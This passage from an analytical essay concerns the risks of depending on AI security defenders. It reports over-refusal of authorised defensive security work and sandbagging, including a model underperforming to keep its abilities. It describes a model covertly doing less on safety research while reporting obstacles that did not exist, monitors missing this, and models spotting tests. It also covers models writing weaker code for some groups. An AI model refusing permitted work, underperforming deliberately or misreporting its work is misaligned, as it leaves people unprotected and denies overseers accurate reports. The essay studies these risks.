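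A hospital may therefore keep its whole security team and still lose part of its protection. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, worries about this in medicine. People usually expect a human expert to oversee an AI's decisions, but that oversight helps less if the expert puts in less effort. He adds that experts may feel pressure to agree with the AI, since they would have to defend themselves if they overruled it and were wrong.

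### Safeguards that seem to do nothing

Managers can also remove other safeguards deliberately, and the figures may make this look sensible. Suppose that intruders attack a hospital ten times a year and that its team of analysts catches half of the attacks that reach it, so the team stops five a year. The hospital then installs an AI defender that stops 98 per cent of attacks before they reach the analysts. Only one attack every five years now gets through to the analysts, who still catch half, so they stop one every ten years. A manager who compares ten years of salaries with one stopped attack might well close the team. But the analysts are as good as before, and they would again stop five attacks a year if the defender broke down.

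Sometimes rules let people drop one protection because they have another. When the American emergency agency FEMA certifies a levee, it changes the official flood zones behind the levee, which affects the price of flood insurance and whether homeowners have to buy it. A homeowner who then cancels the policy saves on premiums but has no flood insurance if the levee fails.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar danger in alignment research. Work that makes today's AI systems behave well could persuade people that AI is generally safe, so that they neglect laws or precautions they will need for more capable systems. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved badly in public in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think the failure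 to do so may have been good for the world, because the episode drew attention to alignment problems and did little harm. A defender's small, obvious failures might also protect people by giving them a reason to keep their other safeguards.

### The dangerous valley

If small failures keep people cautious, a system that rarely fails may be more dangerous than one that often does. Guest and colleagues call a related problem the "dangerous valley". A developer will not release an AI system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. It can release a very safe system with little risk to anyone. Systems in between are safe enough for the developer to profit from but not safe enough to benefit society, because other people would bear much of the loss. Making a system safer may move it into this valley.

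Suppose a defender is worth $20 million a year to its developer and a hospital together. A serious failure would cost the two of them $80 million and cost patients another $920 million. The developer and the hospital gain on average if the yearly chance of failure is below 20/80, or 25 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of failure, nobody installs the defender. Cutting the chance to 10 per cent makes society worse off, because the hospital then installs the defender and society loses an average of $80 million a year (0.1 × $1,000 million − $20 million).

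This argument holds even if nobody misjudges the risk. Guest and colleagues assume that the developer knows fairly well how safe the system is and goes ahead because others share the harm. Reliance makes the valley deeper, because a system that has worked for years gives people time to act in ways that would make its failure more harmful. They may also learn less from those years than they think.

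If one levee has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and another has a 3 per cent chance, the first has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through thirty years without a failure, and the second about 40 per cent. A clean thirty-year record is therefore less than twice as likely for the safer levee as for the other, and by then people have had thirty years to build behind both.

An AI defender's record may be even weaker evidence, because the developer can replace the model at any time. Kahn and colleagues describe research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. They also note that drivers can receive new automated features in an overnight software update, with written notes and no test. Hospital staff could similarly keep trusting a defender because of years of good work by a version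 they no longer have.

### When the developer withdraws the defender

A developer may also withdraw a defensive model that is working well. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to change or stop the use of a model after its release, in case it turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. A developer can do this if customers reach the model through the developer's own service, but not if they hold copies of it. Keeping this control is a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, but for a hospital that depends on the model to watch its network, being cut off has the same immediate effect as a breakdown, even if the developer acted for good reasons. The developer can, however, give notice of a planned withdrawal, while a breakdown comes without warning.

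Defenders who get early or special access to a powerful model through a programme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing could struggle to replace it if they lost access, since there may be no publicly available model as capable. However, an organisation that joins such a programme may not depend on it, since its staff may still search for flaws as they did before. Estimating how much harm a suspension would do therefore requires knowing what each member has changed since joining, not just which organisations are members.

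### When relying on protection makes sense

Relying on protection can still be reasonable. People build behind levees because the land is useful, and protection would lose much of its value if nobody changed their behavior in response to it.

Total harm can also fall even though people take more risk. Imagine a river that floods a valley one year in twenty and destroys all the property there. A levee cuts this to one year in a hundred, and people respond by building 50 per cent more property. Their average yearly loss drops from 5 per cent of the original property's value to 1.5 per cent. Property would have to grow fivefold before the average loss returned to its old level. But a flood that gets past the levee destroys 50 per cent more than it would have without the levee. Premise 3 is therefore false of the levee, even though the levee is well worth having.

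Home buyers seem to value the protection. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* compares repeated sales of the same properties and finds that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3 to 4 per cent. But levees also increase flood risk in nearby areas and lower home values there by 1 to 5 per cent.

In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and showed no detectable decline from their starting performance after it was removed. The trial measured detection, not risk-taking, so it doesn't rule out that they became careless in other ways. But it is evidence against the idea that relying on an AI safeguard always destroys people's ability to work without it.

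The levee and Polish colonoscopy results also suggest smaller changes in behaviour than the invented ones in the loss model. If exposure and the share of attacks that get past the fallback each grew by half, roughly in line with those results, a total failure would cause 2.25 times the baseline loss rather than twenty times. But neither field is much like hospital security, and the Polish doctors had worked with AI for only three months.

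The case for the levee also assumes that the chance of a flood stays the same as exposure grows, since building a town beside a river does not make the river rise. This assumption may not hold for AI defenders. Criminals look for targets with more to lose, and a misaligned defender could stop working when the most people depended on it. The chance of failure would then rise with exposure, and the average loss could pass its old level long before property had grown fivefold.

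## Do AI systems do less defensive work than they could?

An AI defender can keep working and still fail people by doing less than it could. This is neglect, whatever the cause. As the loss model showed, even a little neglect can leave people who rely on a defender worse off than if they had never adopted it.

### Four explanations for a missed flaw

Suppose the hospital's AI reads an infusion pump's code and reports no problems, and a year later an outsider finds a serious flaw in the code. The AI may have been unable to find the flaw. That isn't strictly neglect, since the AI did all it could, but people have to rule it out before they look for another cause. The AI may have refused part of the job because its training taught it to avoid anything that resembles hacking. It may also have made little effort. If its training rewarded reports that looked thorough, it could have learned to write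 them without doing the slow work, at least where nobody could easily check. Or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it could.

The hospital could get the same empty report in all four cases, but further tests might tell them apart.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI misses the flaw however people word the request, train it for the task or check its work |
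| Refusal | The AI finds the flaw when someone rewords the request without changing the technical work |
| Low effort | The AI does better when people can score the result, and does equally poor work on other tasks that are hard to check |
| Sandbagging | The AI shows the same skill elsewhere, but does worse when success would have a result it has some reason to avoid |

This evidence is rarely conclusive. An AI that sandbagged under every wording would look like one that lacked the skill. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a proposal for catching misaligned models, says that tests of behaviour do not clearly separate errors from intentional bad behaviour. The causes can also combine, for example if an AI has doubts about a task and so does only half of it.

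### Refusals at a student competition

Refusal is the easiest cause to measure, because an AI that refuses usually says so. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders in an authorised contest, so each refusal denied help to someone entitled to it.

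The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. These figures include vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional.

The models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. They also refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, 22.7 per cent about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 per cent about responding to an incident. They refused none of the requests about reading system logs, which rarely involve language an attacker would use.

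The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the rate of 11.2 per cent for other prompts. The paper describes the other prompts as equivalent in meaning, but it compares different prompts that students wrote, so the tasks may have differed as well as the wording.

These terms also explain only a small share of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 5 per cent of prompts contained one, and that roughly seven in eight refusals came from prompts that didn't. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only the listed terms and any claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. Refusals therefore seem to depend on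 how closely a request resembles a harmful one, and defensive requests often resemble harmful ones closely.

Students who stated their authorisation, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, got more refusals (21.8 per cent, against 11.6 per cent for everyone else). The researchers' explanation is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. When the researchers removed the claims but kept the technical request unchanged, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. This supports their explanation, but chance could account for some of the fall, because a model may answer a prompt that it refused the first time, and the paper doesn't report resending the original prompts as a comparison.

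The highest rate in the study, 50 per cent, was for prompts with both a security term and a claim of authorisation. This figure deserves little weight because the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

The study used a program that searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35 per cent as refusals, while the program counted 50 per cent. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper bounds. The reported agreement between the two counts implies that about a third of the answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed a few real ones.

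All three models date from 2024, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The problem still existed in early 2026, however. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a security request, then accepted one with the same substance but a different preamble.

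A student who gets a refusal can reword the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents that work alone, since an agent might fail at one step, leave the system exposed and still report that it had finished. They did not test agents, but a defensive agent's instructions would probably say that it has permission to analyse threats, and such claims made refusals more likely in this study. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but this effect disappeared when the request included security terms or a claim of authorisation.

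AI models can do less defensive work without any hostile aim. Developers trained them to refuse dangerous requests, and the training also stopped them from helping defenders. Simply removing that training would help attackers who word their requests the same way. A hospital that is openly refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere, so an open refusal is less dangerous than neglect that nobody notices.

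### Why a power-seeking AI would neglect safety work in particular

Carlsmith's term "differential sabotage" describes a much more hostile kind of neglect. Suppose an AI wants power that people would not willingly give it. Work that makes AI systems safer, or computers harder to break into, would make that power harder to get, while work that makes AI more capable might not. The AI would then have a reason to do the safety work badly and the other work well. Carlsmith counts cybersecurity as safety work because secure computers make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself elsewhere or take over other machines. A power-seeking AI assigned to find security flaws would therefore have a reason to let some go unfixed.

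Differential sabotage would be harder to correct than low effort, for reasons Carlsmith gives in his essay on automating alignment research. If an AI does poor work wherever people struggle to check it, AI research and other work that companies want to automate also suffer. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, since companies will spend heavily to fix a problem that costs them money. Differential sabotage wouldn't affect the profitable work, so the same commercial pressure would do little to expose it. It would also tend to do more damage than ordinary bad work, because the AI would fail in ways chosen to undermine people's safety efforts.

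Carlsmith thinks it "quite unlikely" that current models are scheming, by which he means actively pursuing power in ways their overseers would object to. To scheme, an AI must, among other things, understand its own situation, be able to plan and have goals that extend far into the future. It may not need all of these to do useful safety work. For example, a hospital's flaw-finder could contribute to the hospital's long-term security while aiming only to finish the file in front of it.

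Differential sabotage is testable. If two tasks need the same skill and are equally hard to check, a power-seeking AI should do worse on the one that improves safety. Inability and low effort should affect both tasks about equally. Refusal is harder to separate from sabotage this way, because an AI may have more doubts about one task than the other.

### Ability and inclination

Researchers have shown many times that models can sandbag. In a well-known study, a model that was told to answer questions wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information did so, although it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that several models deliberately scored below their usual level on a test of general knowledge when prompts told them what score to get.

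These experiments concern tests of ability, where a model might underperform to avoid restrictions. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from holding back on work such as security review or monitoring, where people's safety depends on the result. Its researchers trained models to look for flaws in code and withhold the ones that were hard to find. This behavior is very close to what the hospital fears, but it resulted from that training.

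In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of this kind reveal little about what models would do if left alone. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences. When he went through recordings of the lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

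An AI model that fails after someone tells it to fail shows that it can follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish this ability from an inclination to underperform without being asked. They point out that the instructed study cannot rule out the simpler explanation that models tend to do what users tell them. Their argument also suggests that the experiment with target scores may have mainly measured obedience, since the models that were better at following instructions were more prone to sandbagging.

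Some later evidence has the same weakness. OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes strategically underperformed in tests of whether it could evade monitoring. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says much of the evidence came from tests in which researchers deliberately pushed the model to do this.

One study is harder for the sceptics to dismiss because nobody directly told the model to fail. Researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and information that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the test questions correctly. It did worse than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues do not criticise this study specifically, but they object to experiments that give a model two conflicting goals, because a model that pursues the second may still be following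 instructions.

In a follow-up, *Ablations for "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming"*, researchers changed the consequences of a high score to see what Claude 3.5 Sonnet was responding to. The model did not underperform when it had reason to believe a high score would make its developers very sad, so it wasn't simply trying to please them. It did underperform when a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities, even if losing them would make it more helpful to users. The researchers suggest it behaved as if its goal were to stay in use with its abilities intact.

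This weakens the claim that models sandbag only out of obedience. It doesn't show how often a model would sandbag in ordinary use, because the researchers still wrote the situation that gave it a reason to. But an AI defender could come across a similar reason by accident in real work, for example if the hospital's files included a memo about replacing the AI once it had cleared the backlog of flaws.

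### Tests on safety research

Summerfield and colleagues wanted experiments with proper comparisons, and two later investigations provide them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran one of these at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also worked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and had chances to do its work badly. The researchers varied whether the work concerned safety or ordinary improvements, whether it would change the model itself or another one, and whether a user was present.

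These tests found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some of the transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of those and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would make models less autonomous or contribute directly to their own training. The neglect in these tests was therefore mostly open refusal.

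However, a model might behave well because it suspects a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident it won't be caught. The problem has since grown. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought its results for GPT-6 Astra were of limited use because the model recognised tests so often.

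The other investigation began with complaints from OpenAI's researchers, who noticed during their work in August 2026 that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project, then moved quickly after switching to another model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report that OpenAI published on 4 November, the company's researchers then took the same code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable.

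Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both. Neither inability nor a general habit of low effort easily explains Astra's gap, because both versions had the same technical work and marking scheme.

OpenAI then removed different kinds of run to see how much of the gap was left.

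| Runs included | Gap in completion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to hide reduced help | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra's written reasoning expressed some ethical doubt but no decision to hold back. This suggests excessive caution but doesn't prove it, because the doubts might have been a sign of something else that made those runs go badly. The gap also grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which supports the same explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who suggests that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse them openly.

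The gap grew from almost zero at the start of reinforcement learning to 6 points by the end. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its work. One of the automated graders used in training gave somewhat higher scores to covertly reduced help than to either open refusal or full help, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the problem. The gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the effect of one set of training examples from the finished model, but they could not show that those examples alone explained the behaviour.

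OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning. On present evidence, the result looks more like an undisclosed refusal than Carlsmith's differential sabotage. Astra was still sandbagging when it decided to do less and not tell the user, because it underperformed deliberately, even if out of caution.

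The finding answers part of the sceptics' case, because nobody told Astra to do worse, the researchers had a matched comparison, and the problem first appeared in everyday use. It also supports the sceptics' advice to consider ordinary explanations before sinister ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi also quotes, drew a more alarming lesson from the surprise, namely that developers do not understand what is going on inside their models and should back off.

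People who depend on an AI's defensive work can be harmed when it does less than it could, even if its motive is caution. Suppose a hospital's defender could stop 98 attacks in 100, but its work fell by about three-eighths, as Astra's did. It would then stop about 61. With the reliance assumed in the loss model, the hospital would lose about 15.5 units a year, compared with 2 if it had never adopted a defender. Nothing suggests that network defence would suffer to the same degree, but neglect can push losses above the bound without any hostile aim.

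### Evidence from systems in use

The clearest evidence from real use concerns refusals by older models and covert underperformance by Astra. In 0.25 per cent of the safety and alignment tasks in OpenAI's internal records, Astra explicitly decided to reduce its help without telling the user. The figure for ordinary capability research was 0.11 per cent. These rates probably understate the problem, since most of the gap in the matched tests came from runs with no such stated decision. In one internal case, Astra quietly narrowed its analysis of how attackers could exploit a flaw, which is work a security team might well ask for.

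Developers' usual warning signs may miss this kind of neglect. OpenAI said in September that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which its researchers noticed the underperformance, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean less neglect. The next release may be harder to supervise in one respect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

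In a trial at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the company had set up to sabotage overtly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Anthropic concludes that its pre-release checks would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. But the trial included only five models, and subtle neglect may be much harder to detect.

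None of these investigations found a deployed defender that withheld protection in order to keep people vulnerable, but none followed a patching or monitoring system at an organisation that relied on it. It is also unclear how much protection the students lost because of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their paper doesn't give the result. Even an accurate average rate of neglect would not show whether some people were getting much less protection than others.

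## What happens when a defender protects some people less than others?

Suppose a defender stops 99 per cent of attacks on 95 per cent of its users, but only 40 per cent of attacks on the rest. This is selective underprotection, which means protecting some people, places or systems worse than others. If attackers target all users equally often, the defender stops about 96 per cent of attacks overall (0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 40), and a buyer who saw only that figure would probably be pleased.

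With 100,000 attacks a year, the larger group faces 95,000, of which 950 succeed. The smaller group faces 5,000, of which 3,000 succeed. The smaller group makes up one in twenty users but suffers about three quarters of the successful attacks.

If attackers discover the gap, can choose their targets and don't care whom they hit, all 100,000 attacks will move to the smaller group, where 60,000 will succeed. That is fifteen times as many as when the attacks were spread evenly, even though the defender hasn't changed. In practice, not all attackers would move, because some want a particular victim and others never find the gap. But AI agents would make such gaps much easier for attackers to find.

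### Good on average, ruinous for a few

To see how unequal protection affects the bounded-downside argument, suppose that 100 hospitals in the loss model use the same defender. Each faces ten attacks a year and would lose 2 units a year without the defender. The defender misses 1 per cent of attacks on 95 of the hospitals and 60 per cent of attacks on the other five. As before, reliance multiplies the loss from each missed attack by twenty.

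| Yearly loss per hospital | No defender | Defender, no reliance | Defender, with reliance | No reliance, but attackers move to the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 hospitals | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The five hospitals | 2 | 1.2 | 24 | 24 |
| Average of all 100 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.58 | 1.2 |

Unequal protection alone doesn't violate the bound. If nobody relies on the defender and attackers don't move, even the five hospitals are better off with it. If the hospitals do rely on it, these five lose twelve times as much as they would have without it. A hospital that could survive a loss of 10 units would have to close, even though the average loss across all 100 hospitals would still be lower than before the defender.

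The last column is stronger evidence against premise 3, because the five hospitals have kept all their staff and safeguards. They lose 24 units because the defender protects the other 95 so well that attackers switch to these five, each of which faces 200 attacks a year. Levees have a similar effect when they raise the flood risk nearby.

In principle, the hospitals that gain could compensate the ones that lose. With reliance, the 95 save 1.6 units each, or 152 in total, and the five lose an extra 22 each, or 110 in total. The 95 could pay for the extra damage and still be 42 units ahead. But the five hospitals would first have to show that the defender had protected them less well than it protected the others.

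### Crypto AG's weak machines

For decades, governments that bought weakened cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG failed to prove that they were getting less protection than other customers. The machines were supposed to keep diplomatic and military messages secret. According to *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, unofficially agreed with William Friedman of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1953 to sell secure machines only to friendly countries, so that American intelligence could read messages from the rest. But in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, Hagelin secretly began selling a stronger machine to countries that were not supposed to have it, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

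In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares. This gave them control of the designs as well as the sales. According to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020), secure versions went to NATO countries and Switzerland, and less secure ones to everyone else. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) lists Italy and Spain among the countries the operation monitored, so being an ally may not have guaranteed a secure version.

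The public learned of the ownership in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, *The Washington Post* and Swiss television published a joint investigation based on internal CIA and BND documents. DW reports that more than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, while Dobson and colleagues say over sixty. The customers also paid for the operation. Sales passed 51 million Swiss francs in 1975 alone, and the two agencies shared the profits. The BND withdrew around the end of 1993, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. Intelligence services therefore secretly owned the company for about 48 years, and the policy of selling weaker machines to some customers began 17 years before their ownership did.

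Buyers could check very little. Asking the company's employees was useless because most of them didn't know who owned it. Iran held Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, for nine months on suspicion of spying, but he knew nothing about the arrangement. Suspicious customers could get an upgraded machine, but Dobson and colleagues say it was no more secure than the old one.

Even experts with a machine to examine could not establish whether Crypto AG had deliberately weakened its exports. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the company's former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that it deliberately built weaknesses into machines meant for export. The army's signals specialists did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, when they got one from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported that they could neither prove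 the accusation nor rule it out, although the machine's circuits did not match the description in its user manual.

The police tried again in 1994, after Bühler's case reached the press. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, only two of whom could describe any alleged tampering. The inquiry ended in 1995 without establishing who owned the company. Yet Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German services owned it and that it exported weak machines. The Swiss service told the police it had no evidence that foreign services were behind the company, and used what it knew to read other countries' messages. A weakness that one attacker creates for its own use may therefore help others who find out about it.

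The parliamentary inquiry concluded that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. It considered it important that the authorities could test the machines and even influence their design, which it argued was possible only with suppliers who developed and made their machines in Switzerland. But it also found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold the government insecure equipment, so a buyer with a local supplier still needs people who can find the flaws.

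None of these machines attacked anyone. Even the weak ones probably kept out eavesdroppers who lacked the skill to break them, so a test against ordinary eavesdroppers could have made them look secure. But a government that trusted its machine could use it to send secrets that it would otherwise have sent by courier or not at all. Without a cipher machine, it would at least have known that others could read its messages. According to DW, the CIA and BND passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

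### Insecure code for politically sensitive users

Crypto AG's owners chose whom to protect, but CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that an AI system might treat people differently without anyone choosing that. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike changed only a short description of who the code was for, which was irrelevant to the task.

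Without any such description, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the description mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent. That is an increase of about 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 openly refused 45 per cent of the requests for Falun Gong.

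A buyer who compared ordinary scores would have had little warning. Lawfare reports that a Western open-source model gave vulnerable answers 16 per cent of the time when prompts had no added description, so R1 did not look unusually unsafe.

In a later experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website with user accounts and included several of the sensitive terms in the request. R1 produced a working site for Uyghurs with a page for administrators, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' private data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious. This comparison is less exact than the main test because the two requests differed in more than one phrase.

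On its own, the figure for Tibet would also be weak evidence. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2 per cent is about 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the ordinary rate. With that many comparisons, chance could produce a few gaps as large. The result is more convincing because the company reports the same effect for several topics it had reason to suspect in advance, but it publishes an exact rate only for Tibet.

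Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. A person checked 85 of its judgments and found that it was right 91 per cent of the time about which answers were vulnerable. Random mistakes would mostly make a real gap look smaller, but a model that reacted to the word "Tibet" could produce a gap where none exists, and CrowdStrike doesn't report hiding such words from the model.

CrowdStrike sells protection against security flaws, so it gains if companies worry about code written by AI. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the tests, which is unusually easy because the model is public and CrowdStrike lists the descriptions it used. CrowdStrike tested a DeepSeek model released in January 2025, and the rates may be different for later models.

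CrowdStrike doesn't know why R1 behaved this way, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. R1 could then have learned negative associations with certain names, which could have affected its code as well as its political answers. CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

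### When nobody meant to discriminate

A defender can also protect people unequally for reasons unrelated to politics. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that language models gave worse answers to users described as less educated or less fluent in English, and that some answers were condescending or mocked people's speech. It warns that giving some users worse answers could distribute reliable information unfairly. The researchers studied question answering rather than defence, and they did not measure the effects on real users. But someone who reports a suspicious email to an AI security assistant also has to describe it in words. If the assistant gives worse help to people with poor English, attackers could profit by targeting them.

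A defender can also protect some people less than others because its training included few systems like theirs. A patching AI might do well on the software that large hospitals use and badly on a twenty-year-old scanner that only a few rural clinics still run. This could happen even if the AI's aims were exactly what its developers wanted. To the clinics, the extra break-ins would look much the same as if someone had planned the weaker protection.

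The cause of the gap still matters for fixing it. If the gap is a side effect of training, developers can look for it, add examples and retrain the model, and they have no reason to hide it from their own engineers. Someone who weakens protection on purpose can hide the gap, as Crypto AG's owners did, or move it after a test. A misaligned AI with its own reason to leave certain people exposed could do the same, and its developers might not know the gap exists. None of the evidence here shows an AI system doing this.

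Some people may get less protection because they have no access to the best defender. An organisation outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, knows that it lacks the restricted model, so it has no reason to drop its other safeguards. It is better off than a customer who pays for protection and unknowingly gets a weaker version. But it can still end up less safe than before if attackers switch from members to outsiders. Restricting access may still be right if a wider release would help attackers more than defenders.

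### Why the victims may be unable to prove it

A large gap is easy to prove if people can see the attacks. In the example of 100 hospitals, each of the five poorly protected ones would suffer about six successful attacks a year, while a typical hospital would suffer one every ten years. If the hospitals shared their records, they would soon notice the gap. But some attacks cause no visible damage. If someone were secretly reading a government's messages, the government would have no failed machine to report, and it might blame a spy for any secrets that got out.

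Smaller gaps are hard to prove even when every failure is visible. At the rates CrowdStrike measured, a company in Tibet that asked R1 for 20 programs should expect about five vulnerable ones, compared with about four for a customer elsewhere. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size by the usual statistical standard would require roughly 400 programs written with the sensitive description and another 400 without it. A research team can generate those in a day, but a customer with one insecure program cannot show that another customer would have received a better one.

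The people affected may not know what they have in common. Hospitals might compare results by size or region and find no pattern if the defender does badly only with one old scanner or one phrase in its instructions. The developer is better placed to search for such patterns because it can see many customers' records, but it could find something that costs it money. In the Crypto AG case, Swiss intelligence withheld evidence that the police needed.

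Victims may also prefer to say nothing. Swissinfo notes that after the 2020 revelations about Crypto AG, the governments it had helped others spy on were especially quiet, because any comment would have admitted their own negligence. A hospital could have similar reasons to keep a break-in private, particularly if it had dismissed its security staff after buying the defender. If a hospital did complain, the vendor could truthfully reply that its product stops 96 per cent of attacks.

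## What harm follows when a defender wrongly says that all is well?

False assurance is a wrong report of safety that people act on, and it can do more damage than silence. A hospital wrongly told by its defender that its network is clean may cancel an outside inspection, reconnect a suspect machine or send the night analyst home. If the defender had crashed and sent nothing, the hospital would have had no new reason to drop those precautions.

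### How much an all-clear should reassure

Suppose the owner of a computer system thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has compromised it. Her defender catches 90 per cent of compromises, never raises a false alarm, and reports that her system is clean. Out of 1,000 systems like hers, 100 are compromised, and the defender misses 10 of those. It gives the all-clear to these 10 and to the 900 uncompromised systems, so the chance that hers is compromised falls to 10 in 910, or about 1.1 per cent.

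But suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the defender conceals every compromise. Of the 100 compromised systems, 20 get a false all-clear because the defender conceals the compromise, and 8 of the other 80 get one because an honest defender misses it. So 28 of the 928 systems with an all-clear are compromised, and the right figure is 3.0 per cent.

The difference matters if the owner drops her precautions whenever the chance of a compromise is below 2 per cent. That rule makes sense if the precautions cost 2 units a year and prevent a loss of 100 units from a compromise. If she takes the report at face value, she saves 2 units by dropping them but accepts an expected loss of 3.0. Without any report, she would still have put the chance of a compromise at 10 per cent and kept them. Believing the report therefore leaves her about 1 unit worse off on average, and she could make the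 same mistake whenever the chance of concealment is above about 9 per cent.

A good record may not help an owner tell whether a defender is concealing problems. An honest defender would clear 91 per cent of such systems, while a concealing one would clear them all. If the defender checks ten separate systems and clears every one, the chance that it is concealing problems rises from 20 to 39 per cent, yet many owners would trust it more.

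### A bomb detector that detected nothing

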